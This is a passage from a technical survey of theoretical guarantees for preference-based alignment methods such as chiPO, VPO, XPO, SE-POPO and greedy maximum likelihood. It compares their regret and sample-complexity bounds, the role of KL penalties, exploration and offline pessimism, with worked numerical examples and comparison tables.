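K_π measures coverage when the compared responses come from the reference policy. If a fitted reward has a typical error of ε on differences between those responses, its average error on π's responses, relative to the reference's, is at most about ε√K_π. The penalty therefore rises with the uncertainty that pessimism is meant to account for.

χ²-preference optimization (χPO) replaces log z in DPO with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clips the resulting reward differences. The logarithm keeps all probabilities positive, so one can still express the reward in terms of the policy. χPO needs neither a separate imitation term nor a calibration policy.

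The guarantee holds for every comparison policy π at once. Up to constants that depend on the range of the rewards and the size of the policy class, the loss relative to π is at most

√(K_π/n) + β · K_π + 1/(βn).

With β of order 1/√n, the loss is of order K_π/√n. Tuning β to a particular comparison policy improves this to √(K_π/n). These rates require only that the policy class contain the best policy under the combined χ² and KL penalty and that implicit reward differences be bounded; the class need not be convex. In the counterexample, χPO comes within order 1/√n of always returning a₀.

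The drawback of χPO's guarantee is that its measure of coverage, K_π, compares the probabilities of whole texts. For a policy that always returns the 100-token text from the earlier calibration example, K_π is about 10³⁰. The coefficient C_π of Liu and colleagues could still be small for this policy, because comparisons of other texts may reveal the same features of the reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier guarantees use such tighter measures and that their own technique does not seem to allow them. χPO therefore has the better guarantee when the class of rewards is irregular, while RPO and VPO can have the better one when the class is convex and simple.

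*Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) takes another approach to fixed data. Its method, preference-based value optimization (PVO), is designed for sequential decision problems in which annotators compare whole trajectories. Despite the similar abbreviation, PVO is not a variant of VPO. It learns a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state and action, by minimizing a "value alignment loss". For each compared pair, this loss takes the difference in total reward implied by the value function, subtracts the difference under a reward learned from the preferences, and squares the result.

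Kang and Oh prove that PVO needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of its target, so the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√N. PVO adds no hyperparameter for preference learning, so it has no counterpart to α to tune. Their previous method, from *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also had a bound on the number of samples, but its training was unstable. They tested both methods on continuous control tasks, so the results do not show how PVO would compare with VPO on language models.

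## What is proved when new comparisons are collected

On a fixed dataset, the guarantee depends on which responses the comparisons happen to cover. Online, the learner's own policy decides what annotators see. Each round t of online VPO has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt and two responses to it from the current policy π_t.
2. Ask an annotator which response is better, and add the comparison to the dataset D.
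3. Refit the reward with s = +1, by minimizing ℓ(r, D) − αJ\*(r) over all comparisons so far, and make the best policy for that reward π_(t+1).

The regret over T rounds is the sum of J\*(r\*) − J(r\*, π_t). If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round goes to zero.

### The guarantee for linear rewards

Cen and colleagues keep the assumptions of their offline theorem: rewards φ(x, y)·θ that are linear in d fixed features, lie between −C and C, and average zero under a fixed π_cal. Their theorem states that with probability 1 − δ, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

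Regret ≤ e^(2C + C/β) · √(κdT),

when the strength is of order

α = e^(−(2C + C/β)) · √(T/(κ · min{d log T, T})).

As before, κ is the largest value of π_cal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, the same rate as for upper-confidence-bound methods that observe rewards directly. If the learner collects M pairs per round instead of one, the bound falls by a factor of √M and α rises by the same factor.

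The bound has a good rate but a very large constant. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e¹², or about 163,000. The recommended α is correspondingly tiny, about 0.00006 for κ = 1, d = 10 and T = 10,000. In the earlier two-response example, optimism had the same effect as deleting α losses from the data, so with this α it would be equivalent to deleting 0.00006 of one loss.

### How the proof works

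The proof splits each round's loss in the way described earlier:

J\*(r\*) − J(r\*, π_t) = [J\*(r\*) − J\*(r_t)] + [J(r_t, π_t) − J(r\*, π_t)],

where r_t is the reward behind π_t. The first bracket is the undershoot, the amount by which r_t understates the best achievable value. The second is the prediction error, the average of r_t − r\* over the policy's own responses.

The undershoot is at most [ℓ(r\*, D) − ℓ(r_t, D)]/α, by the inequality that follows from the definition of the estimate. The earlier discussion used only the fact that the difference in brackets is at most 2 log(|R|/δ) for a class of |R| rewards. The proof needs a sharper version:

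ℓ(r\*, D) − ℓ(r_t, D) ≤ 2 log(|R|/δ) − 2 · (total past disagreement between r_t and r\*).

The disagreement in an earlier round s is the expected squared Hellinger distance between the preference probabilities that r_t and r\* assign to a pair drawn from π_s. This squared distance is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over the two possible outcomes of the comparison, where p and q are the probabilities that r_t and r\* give each outcome. The negative term will offset the prediction errors.

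For linear rewards, the prediction error in round t is w_t·x_t, where w_t = θ_t − θ\* is the error in the parameters and x_t is the average feature vector of π_t's responses. The error can be large only if x_t points in a direction that earlier policies did not explore, because otherwise r_t would already fit the data poorly. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. The newness of x_t is its squared length in a norm that shrinks along directions already visited, and the lemma bounds the sum of these squared lengths, each capped at 1, by about 2d log T. With a single feature that always equals 1, the newness in round t is about 1/t, which sums to about log T over T rounds. With d features, such a sum can build up in each of d directions, which gives the factor of d.

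Write D_T for this total. For any μ > 0, the lemma and two standard inequalities bound the sum of the prediction errors by

D_T/(2μ) + (μ/2) · Σ (w_t·x_s)²

plus smaller terms, where the sum runs over all pairs of rounds with s < t. Each square (w_t·x_s)² measures how wrong the current reward is about an earlier policy's average response. Cen and colleagues show that it is at most

2(3 + e^(2C))² · e^(2C/β) · κ

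times the disagreement in round s. If μ is small enough, the negative term in the undershoot bound therefore cancels all of these squares. Taking the largest μ for which this works leaves

2T log(|R|/δ)/α + α · κ · D_T · A²/4, where A = (3 + e^(2C)) · e^(C/β).

A larger α reduces the first term, which comes from the undershoot, and increases the second, which comes from prediction error. The theorem's α balances T/α against ακD_TA² and gives the stated bound.

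### How the bound grows with the number of features

This balance leaves out log(|R|/δ). Cen and colleagues assume a finite class of rewards in the proof and refer to a standard covering argument for the general case, which replaces the whole class with a fine grid of parameters. The number of points in a d-dimensional grid fine enough for T rounds grows like T^d, so log|R| is about d log T. Notation that hides logarithmic factors therefore also hides a factor of d here.

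With the theorem's α, the first term is then of order d · √(dT), and the regret grows like d^(3/2)√T, not like √(dT). Raising α by a factor of √log(|R|/δ) balances the two terms again and improves the bound to

e^(2C + C/β) · √κ · d√T.

The retuned α is of order √(T/κ)/A and no longer depends on d. Upper-confidence-bound methods with linear rewards also usually have regret bounds of order d√T, so the comparison with them still holds after the dependence on d is corrected.

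### Why pairs from the current policy are a problem

The factor e^(C/β) enters at one step of the proof. Comparisons give information only about reward differences, so the proof has to express the error w_t·x_s as a difference too. Calibration makes this possible because both r_t and r\* average zero under π_cal. The error w_t·x_s is therefore the average error in the reward difference between a response from π_s and one from π_cal.

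The algorithm never collects such pairs, since both of its responses come from π_s. The proof accounts for this difference using the largest value of the ratio π_cal(y|x)/π_s(y|x), which measures how much π_s may underrepresent a response from π_cal. Because rewards lie between −C and C, this ratio can reach κ · e^(2C/β), and its square root appears in the regret bound.

A small example shows that the algorithm itself can need exponentially many rounds, so the problem is not just a loose proof. Suppose a prompt has two responses, a and b, which the reference policy produces equally often, and let π_cal be the reference policy. Calibration forces the two rewards to be θ and −θ for some θ between −C and C. Training starts at the reference, so there is a 50% chance that the first two responses are identical, and comparing a response with itself yields no information. The value term is then largest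 at both θ = C and θ = −C. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, either choice gives one response all but about two billionths of the probability. The next pair almost certainly consists of two copies of that response, so the dataset still contains no information.

On average, it takes about 240 million rounds, or about e^(2C/β)/2 in general, before a pair contains both responses. If b is truly better by 1 and the learner breaks the tie in favor of a each time, the policy loses about 1 per round until then. Breaking the tie at random each round about halves the loss, but the learner learns nothing more. The theorem guarantees a small average loss only once T is of order e^(4C + 2C/β), so its dependence on β is about right for this way of sampling.

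Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a similar result with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and π_cal puts more than half of its probability on a. If the first pair does not include a, the value term favors rewards that make b or c much better than a, because those rewards allow the largest improvement over π_cal. The policy then produces only b and c, even though the uncertainty is about how each compares with a. For any α, there is at least a 16% chance that every policy after the first falls short by at least 0.5 for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward allowed. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

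A simple change removes the problem from the proof. If the learner draws one response from π_t and the other from π_cal, the collected pairs are exactly the ones that the proof needs. The ratio disappears, along with κ, and the bound becomes

e^(2C) · d√T

up to constants and logarithms. In the two-response example, half of all rounds now compare a with b. For d = 10, C = 1 and β = 0.1, the number of rounds that brings the average loss below 0.1 falls from about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ to about 550,000, if one ignores constants and logarithms in both cases. The matching α is of order √T/e^(2C), or about 14 for T = 10,000, instead of a few hundred-thousandths.

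This regret counts only the responses from π_t. The responses from π_cal may be much worse, which is a problem if users read them and not just annotators. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) divides online methods into symmetric and non-symmetric by how they draw the two responses. By that division, VPO as published is symmetric and the modified version is not.

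### XPO and general policy classes

XPO, the concurrent method by Xie and colleagues, already samples in this way. The reference policy supplies the second response and also acts as the calibration policy. After t rounds, XPO picks the policy that minimizes

a · Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i) − Σ log σ(β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))),

where ỹ_i is the reference policy's response in round i and a > 0 is the exploration weight. Xie and colleagues explain the choice of sampling by noting that drawing both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail when β is small, even if the reference policy covers good responses well.

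Their analysis starts from an identity that holds for every policy π. Let e(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r\*(x, y) be the error of the policy's implicit reward, and let π\* be the best policy. Then

J(r\*, π\*) − J(r\*, π) = β · E_ref[log π(y|x) − log π\*(y|x)] + E_π[e] − E_ref[e].

This is VPO's split written in terms of policies. The first part is the undershoot, because the value term equals −β times the average log-ratio under the calibration policy. The other two terms are the prediction error on π's responses relative to the error on the reference policy's responses, and any shift that depends only on the prompt cancels between them. The identity also holds with any other distribution in place of the reference, so the method works with any fixed source of second responses. Xie and colleagues also allow some sources that change over time, such as an even mixture of all policies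 so far.

Nothing here requires linear rewards, but the proof needs a replacement for the elliptical potential lemma. Xie and colleagues use coverability, which for a class Π of policies is

C_cov = min over μ of max over π and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where π ranges over Π and μ over all distributions of responses. For simplicity, this version has a single prompt. If C_cov is small, one distribution covers everything that any policy in the class might produce. The learner does not need to know μ. Its existence is enough, because every policy then draws on a limited common pool of responses, and errors cannot keep turning up in new places.

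For a single prompt, the minimum is the sum, over all responses, of each response's highest probability under any policy in Π. This sum is never larger than the number of policies or the number of responses, and it can be far smaller than the ratio of a policy's probability to the reference's. For example, suppose Π contains only the reference policy and a policy that almost always returns the earlier 100-token text, to which the reference gives probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The ratio for that text is about 10³⁰, but C_cov is below 2.

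The theorem makes three assumptions. The class Π contains π\*, total rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and |log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| is at most V_max/β for every policy in Π. With a suitable exploration weight, the best policy π̂ among those from all rounds satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant,

J\*(r\*) − J(r\*, π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T/T).

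Identifying the best policy in the list takes some validation data. The theorem sets a to a constant times

β/((V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max)) · √(log(|Π|T/δ)/(T · C_cov)).

By the earlier conversion, this corresponds to a VPO strength of aT/β at the end of training, which grows like √T, as in VPO's theorem.

XPO's bound contains no factor of e^(1/β). With R_max = 1, its exponential factor is e², or about 7.4, compared with 163,000 for VPO at C = 1 and β = 0.1. The comparison is rough, partly because C = 1 allows rewards from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Setting R_max to 2 to match raises XPO's factor to e⁴, or about 55. VPO's bound also depends on the number of features and κ, while XPO's depends on coverability and the size of the policy class. Finally, VPO's theorem limits the regret over all rounds, whereas XPO's applies to one selected policy.

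The difference matters most when β is small. With β = 0.01, a reward lead of 1 is enough to make the 100-token text the best policy's usual response, because the KL penalty for always returning it is only about 0.69. At this β, VPO's factor e^(C/β) is e¹⁰⁰ for C = 1. Xie and colleagues stress the small-β case because letting β shrink as a power of 1/T turns their theorem into a guarantee for the reward without the KL penalty. With a factor of e^(1/β), the bound stays meaningful only if β shrinks no faster than about 1/log T.

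Coverability can also be large. If a model's parameters allow it to concentrate on any one of a million texts, C_cov is at least about a million, even if most of those texts are near-copies. In general, C_cov is bounded only by e^(V_max/β), which is again exponential, and by the number of possible responses. A more general version of the theorem replaces C_cov with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which measures how often errors can appear in new places given how the rewards generalize. For linear problems, it gives bounds polynomial in the number of features.

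XPO's theorem also has the two limits described earlier. It does not cover interactions with random outside events, and it assumes that training finds the exact minimizer of a nonconvex loss in every round.

### The cost of a weak comparison policy

Replacing e^(C/β) with e^(2R_max) still leaves a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Xie and colleagues call such a factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model that appears in all earlier guarantees. The factor arises because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. Suppose two responses have rewards 6 and 8, and the learner compares each of them only with a poor response whose reward is 0. Their expected win rates are 99.75% and 99.97%, or about 2.5 and 0.3 losses per 1,000 comparisons, so telling them apart takes thousands of labels. In a direct comparison, the better response would win 88% of the time,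 and a few dozen labels would be enough.

Li and Yan turn this into a lower bound for the sampling that XPO uses. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, r_max and r_max − 2, and a reference policy that nearly always returns the worst one. If the reference produces the two good responses rarely enough, then with a fixed positive probability the optimistic method rates them as equally good for a number of rounds that grows like e^(r_max). The loss stays above 0.01 throughout those rounds for any α. Drawing the second response from a fixed policy instead of the current one therefore replaces an exponential dependence on 1/β with an exponential dependence on the range of rewards. This helps when β is small and rewards span only a few units, but not when some responses are almost certain to beat others.

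Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the remaining exponential dependence on R_max by replacing the comparison policy as training progresses. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. In each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler supplies the second response in every comparison. The first sampler is the reference policy, and each later sampler is the policy produced by the previous stage.

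Each stage runs a subroutine called POPO. The optimism in VPO and XPO favors rewards under which the best policy has a high value, while POPO's favors rewards under which the best policy's responses would usually beat the sampler's. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the learner never has to convert a difference in probabilities into a possibly much larger difference in rewards. After T rounds, POPO's average win rate against the sampler is within order √(d/T) of the best policy's, ignoring logarithms, the size of the reward class and a term proportional to β.

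A high win rate against a weak sampler does not guarantee a high reward, as the responses with rewards 6 and 8 show. It does guarantee some progress. If the best response beats the sampler's almost every time, then POPO finds responses that also beat it most of the time, and these must have a reward higher by at least a constant. About R_max such steps raise the sampler to within reach of the best response. Then a lemma converts win rates back into rewards. For a response y whose reward is at most 1 above that of the sampler's response y′,

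r\*(x, y\*) − r\*(x, y) ≤ 20R_max · [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where y\* is the best response. The factor in front is proportional to R_max instead of exponential in it.

In total, SE-POPO needs on the order of dR_max⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to other logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best expected reward. The number implied by XPO's bound contains a factor of e^(4R_max). At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000 and e^(4R_max) is about 485 million. At R_max = 1, the constants that both bounds omit could easily make SE-POPO's bound the larger one.

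The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d features of the prompt and the two responses. This differs from VPO's assumption, because passing a linear reward through the logistic function does not give probabilities that are linear in the same features. An appendix extends the result to more general classes using another complexity measure. The theorem for POPO also gives a strength proportional to √(d/(T log|R|)), ignoring a logarithm. When the preference loss is summed over comparisons, the trade-off from VPO's proof requires the reciprocal, which grows like √T.

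The exact bonus requires new responses from the policy during every update, which Mingyu Chen and colleagues found too slow. They instead maximize the average of

σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))

over the sampler's responses y′, and they prove that this changes the guarantee only through a term proportional to β. Like the online VPO term, this bonus lowers the probability of the calibration responses. But it can never exceed 1, and its gradient fades as those responses become rare, whereas VPO's term can fall without limit.

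They also tested the choice of sampling separately, using repeated rounds of DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and no exploration bonus. After two rounds, the model's win rate against its starting point was 87% whether the second response came from the current policy or from the reference. After three, it was 91% with the current policy and 89% with the reference. They report a much larger difference in average reward in favor of the current policy, although the table appears to swap the two third-round averages. So pairs from the current policy did slightly better in practice, even though VPO's worst-case bound is much worse for them. The policy in the two-response example fails because its pairs contain the same response twice, which rarely happens with a language model at ordinary settings because its responses still vary.

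### Letting the calibration policy move

Li and Yan keep the value term but recalibrate it to the current policy in every round. They draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy. Optimism then favors rewards under which another policy would improve on the current one, and the next pair of responses tests whether it does. In the two-response example, if the current policy always returns a, the possible improvement is largest under rewards that make b better. The next policy therefore returns b, and the next pair compares a with b.

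For a single prompt with A possible responses, they prove regret of order

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in A, r_max and log T. A further factor measures how far the reference policy disagrees with human preferences, raised to the power β. The exponent is 1/2 at β = 0, about 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 2/3 at β = 1. They conjecture that a slower rate in T is unavoidable if one wants to eliminate the exponential factors, but they have no proof. The polynomial dependence on A is of little use for language models, where A counts every possible text, and the analysis includes neither prompts nor features through which one response could reveal something about another.

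The result has nevertheless changed how VPO's own group presents the method. In their textbook, Yuxin Chen and colleagues repeat the √T theorem, then acknowledge that a fixed calibration policy can hinder exploration and describe Li and Yan's version as a refinement.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithms. The first row includes the corrected dependence on d.

| Method | Source of second response | Setting | Bound | Exponential factor |
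|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Current policy | Linear rewards | Regret of order d√T | e^(2C + C/β) |
| VPO with modified sampling | π_cal | Linear rewards | Regret of order d√T | e^(2C) |
| XPO | Reference policy | General policy class | Final gap of order √(C_cov/T) | e^(2R_max) |
| SE-POPO | Sampler, replaced after each stage | Linear preference probabilities | dR_max⁷/ε² comparisons | None |
| Li and Yan | Previous policy | One prompt, A responses | Regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | None |

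*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a stronger kind of bound under further conditions. The regret of plain maximum likelihood, measured by the policy's top choices, can then stay bounded however large T becomes. The analysis still relies on a limit on the ratio between policy and reference, and this limit is exponential in the size of the rewards.

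### Explicit bonuses

The older way to implement optimism is to fit the reward by maximum likelihood and then add a bonus to each response based on how uncertain its reward is. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) does this for a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence. In each round, its algorithm refits the reward, adds a bonus derived from a confidence bound, and computes the best policy for the sum. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one, as Li and Yan do.

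*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses bonuses in a problem with two unknown functions, reward and cost. Annotators compare responses once by reward and once by cost, such as harmfulness, and the goal is to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. The method first trains a policy on the reward comparisons with ordinary DPO. It then uses that policy's implicit reward to train a second policy on the cost comparisons, so it needs no separate cost model. A multiplier λ sets how much cost counts against reward, and the algorithm raises λ when the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

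Their guarantee for fixed data depends on how well the two datasets cover both the best policy and the trained policies. The online version adds exploration bonuses to the DPO-style losses, and its guarantee does not depend on the coverage of an initial dataset. VPO's derivation does not carry over directly to this problem, because each comparison reflects either reward or cost, while the policy maximizes a combination of the two.

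VPO's optimism also weights uncertainty differently from a standard confidence bonus. For linear rewards and small shifts, it turns the earlier offline penalty, αu²/(2N), into a bonus, where N is the number of comparisons and u measures how poorly they determine the difference between the policy's average features and those of π_cal. A standard confidence bonus is proportional to u, not u², so VPO gives relatively more weight to policies about which the data provide very little information.

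VPO's u also depends only on the policy's average features. Suppose two unfamiliar responses have opposite features, and π_cal has average features of zero. A policy that returns each response half the time also has average features of zero, so u is zero and the policy earns no bonus. An explicit bonus for each response would still reward this policy, but it requires computing each response's uncertainty. The offline analysis by Wei and colleagues computes it using a separate feature for every pair of prompt and response, which is possible for a small table but not for all the texts a language model can write. VPO's value term, by contrast, needs only the log-probabilities of calibration responses.

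## Deciding whether the value term is needed

The guarantees so far show how well training with the value term can do, but not that training without it does worse. This matters because the term adds a coefficient to tune and makes the online loss nonconvex. Xie and colleagues prove that plain online DPO can fail for a very long time. Other researchers prove that maximum likelihood with a KL penalty can learn faster than VPO and XPO are guaranteed to. Both results hold, but they matter at different values of β.

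### Where plain online DPO gets stuck

Proposition 2.1 in the XPO paper concerns one prompt with two responses, a and b, whose true rewards are 1 and ½. The reference policy produces the better response, a, with probability only

ε = exp(−1/(8β)).

The two candidate policies are the reference and π\*, the best policy for the true reward. Training starts at the reference, so each new pair consists of two copies of b with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Such a pair adds log 2 to the DPO loss under any policy, so its gradient is zero and training stays at the reference. After 1/(2ε) rounds, there is still about a 37% chance that a has never appeared.

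For β below about 0.087, every policy that online DPO produces can therefore fall short of the best policy's value by at least 1/8 for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with constant probability. This is about 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The 1/8 is cautious, since at β = 0.02 the best policy has a value of about 0.87 and the reference about 0.50, a gap of about 0.37.

The value term breaks the tie. When the value is calibrated to the reference policy, it is zero for the reference and positive for π\*, so any α above zero selects π\* after one uninformative pair. If the second response comes from the reference, as in XPO, the next pair almost certainly compares a with b.

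The example makes the missing response easy to find, because the only alternative to the reference policy is the right policy. In a language model, the value term at first barely raises the probability of a very rare response. The proposition proves that passive exploration can fail, but not that gradient training with the value term would find the missing response.

### Why maximum likelihood can still learn quickly

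The case against the term rests on a property of the KL penalty. The best policy π̂ for an estimated reward r̂ loses exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) relative to the best policy for the true reward. For small errors, this is about

Var(r̂ − r\*)/(2β),

where the variance is over the policy's responses. Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. If errors shrink like 1/√t, the loss in round t shrinks like 1/t, and the total over T rounds grows only like log T. Without the penalty, a small error can make the policy switch entirely to a worse response, so the loss can be proportional to the error, and the total grows like √T.

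Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used this property to prove that a learner can come within ε of the best regularized value with on the order of

max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) · log 𝒩

samples, where ε is now the target gap and 𝒩 the covering number of the reward class. Their method first samples from the reference policy and then from an intermediate policy, with no exploration bonus. They also prove that some problems require at least min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) · log 𝒩 samples, so for small ε the rate is the best possible.

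The coverage coefficient D² compares a candidate reward's squared error on any single response with its average squared error on the reference policy's responses. If two rewards differ only on a response that the reference produces with probability p, D² is at least 1/p. In the example from Xie and colleagues, 1/p is about 518 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01. The bound covers that example, but D² is large because the reference rarely produces the better response.

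Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, dropped the separate coverage condition for online learning. In each round, their learner draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and switches to the best policy for that reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is of order

e^(1/β) · d · log(|R|T/δ),

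where d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new responses can reveal errors that past data did not. The same rate holds for preferences that no reward function can describe, a case outside VPO's Bradley–Terry model.

The proof relies on the KL penalty, which, with rewards between 0 and 1, keeps the best policy from changing a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Sampling from the reference therefore eventually covers everything that a candidate policy might produce. How long this takes depends on that factor, which is about 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Each round of greedy sampling can lose at most 2 in regularized value, so the bound is vacuous until T is at least comparable to this factor.

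So there is no contradiction with Proposition 2.1. While the policy equals the reference, greedy sampling and online DPO draw the same pairs and get stuck in the same way. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but a small change to the example shows that a factor close to it is. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference produces the better response with probability e^(−0.9/β). A learner that stays at the reference when the data are uninformative then loses at least about 0.1 per round for ½ · e^(0.9/β) rounds, again with probability about 37%.

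In their simulations, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than two optimistic versions. But the simulations used six responses and β = 1, a setting with little to explore because no candidate policy can change a response's probability by more than a factor of 2.7.

### The responses for which exploration matters

These results suggest a rough test. Suppose a response has probability p under the reference policy and a reward higher by Δ than the usual responses. The best policy returns it more than half the time only if p is above about e^(−Δ/β). Among N pairs drawn from policies close to the reference, it appears about 2Np times, so passive training will probably miss it if p is well below 1/(2N). Exploration therefore matters mainly when

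e^(−Δ/β) < p < 1/(2N).

If p is below the range, the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward, and if it is above, the learner will probably find the response anyway. For Δ = 1, the range disappears at about 11,000 comparisons when β = 0.1, but not until 2.6 × 10²¹ when β = 0.02.

In this test, N counts only comparisons that could reveal something about the response in question. These are usually comparisons on the same or similar prompts, and they may be a tiny share of the dataset. β matters only relative to the size of the rewards. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their language-model runs, which is just above the limit in their proposition, but that limit assumes rewards no higher than 1. With rewards up to 5, β = 0.1 has the same effect as β = 0.02 in the original example.

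### What explicit optimism gains

Optimism can remove the exponential factor while keeping the logarithmic rate. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for general reward classes, and Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, found nearly exact rates for a single prompt with K responses. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to a response's average observed reward after n tries, and then computes the best KL-regularized policy. Its regret is of order

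(K/β) · log²T if T is at least K/β², and √(KT log T) otherwise.

No algorithm can do better in either case by more than logarithmic factors. With ten responses, the faster rate begins after about 1,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 100,000 at β = 0.01. Before then, the KL penalty does not make the problem easier to learn.

KL-UCB observes rewards directly and keeps a count for every response, but a language model can write too many different texts to keep a count for each. The published bounds for VPO and XPO still grow like √T, and no one has proved whether the value term can reach the logarithmic rate without an exponential factor.

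All of these fast rates apply to the regularized value. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may still be suboptimal in ordinary reward, because under a strong penalty a policy can score well by staying near the reference. Coming within ε of a policy π in ordinary reward requires β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) to be at most about ε. The sample size 1/(βε) is then at least KL(π ‖ π_ref)/ε², which is the usual slower rate. The fast rates are therefore most useful to a developer who wants a strong penalty for its own sake, for example to preserve the reference model's other abilities.

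### The same question for fixed data

In offline training, the danger is that a rare bad response wins a comparison by luck. Suppose the reference policy returns a good response, g, 99% of the time and a poor one, c, 1% of the time. The reward of g is 0.5 higher than that of c, and the reward class allows a difference of up to 0.5 in either direction. If 50 pairs are drawn from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that c appears exactly once, and it then beats g 38% of the time. Both happen with a probability of about 14%, and maximum likelihood then rates c 0.5 above g, the largest lead allowed.

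The table shows the resulting policies with and without a pessimistic value term. The term uses α = 7, close to √50, and a calibration policy that always returns g.

| β | Method | Probability of c | Loss in regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximum likelihood | 1.6% | 0.006 |
| 1 | Pessimism | 1.6% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | Maximum likelihood | 60% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | Pessimism | 6.5% | 0.04 |

At β = 1, the KL penalty makes the error harmless, and the value term changes nothing. At β = 0.1, the harm from the error exceeds the difference between the two responses, and pessimism removes most of that harm.

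More data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset can be misleading about rarer responses. At β = 0.02, for every sample size from 50 to about 3 billion, there is a reference policy for which maximum likelihood fails in this way, again with probability about 14%. In all these cases, the data cover the best policy almost perfectly, because that policy nearly always returns g.

The offline theorem of Wu and colleagues is consistent with this. Plain maximum likelihood comes within ε of the best regularized value if the number of comparisons is at least

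6 · (1/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C₀ · log(|R|/δ)/ε,

where C₀ measures how well the data cover pairs from the reference policy. With C₀ = 1, a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 200,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 10¹⁴ at β = 0.1.

Pessimism replaces the exponential factor with one that depends only on how well the reference policy covers the best policy, π\*. We can measure this coverage by C, the largest value of π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is often far smaller than its upper limit of e^(1/β). For example, if π\* only uses responses that the reference produces at least 10% of the time, C is at most about 10 at any β. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a pessimistic method needs only this kind of coverage to reach the 1/ε rate, and that every method needs it.

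Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed most of the remaining distance between the upper and lower bounds. For S prompts and A responses, their pessimistic algorithm has a gap of order

SAC/(βn) if n is at least SAC/β², and √(SAC/n) otherwise,

where n is the number of observed rewards. Both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors. With one prompt, 100 responses, C = 10 and β = 0.1, the faster rate starts at about 100,000 observations. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate when the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the direction that offline VPO adds when it calibrates to the reference.

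These lower bounds apply to every algorithm, so they show that coverage is needed but do not by themselves justify pessimism. The argument for pessimism is that it attains the bounds, while maximum likelihood can fail even when coverage is good. Pessimism does not help when coverage is poor. If a fixed dataset from the example in Proposition 2.1 never includes the better response, the only remedy is to collect comparisons that include it.

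### Fewer labels may still mean a great deal of computation

Online, optimism can reduce the number of labels needed to find a rare response, but someone still has to generate that response. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count these two costs separately. They study log-linear policies and allow the learner to sample from any policy in the class, but it sees a response's features only after sampling it. For small β and enough features, they prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

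min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

samples, unless it requests labels for a constant fraction of all possible responses. In their example, one hidden response has a high reward. The learner can search for the parameters of a policy that produces it, which takes exponentially long in the number of features, or sample until the response turns up. If the base model produces it once in a million attempts, that means about a million samples, however clever the exploration.

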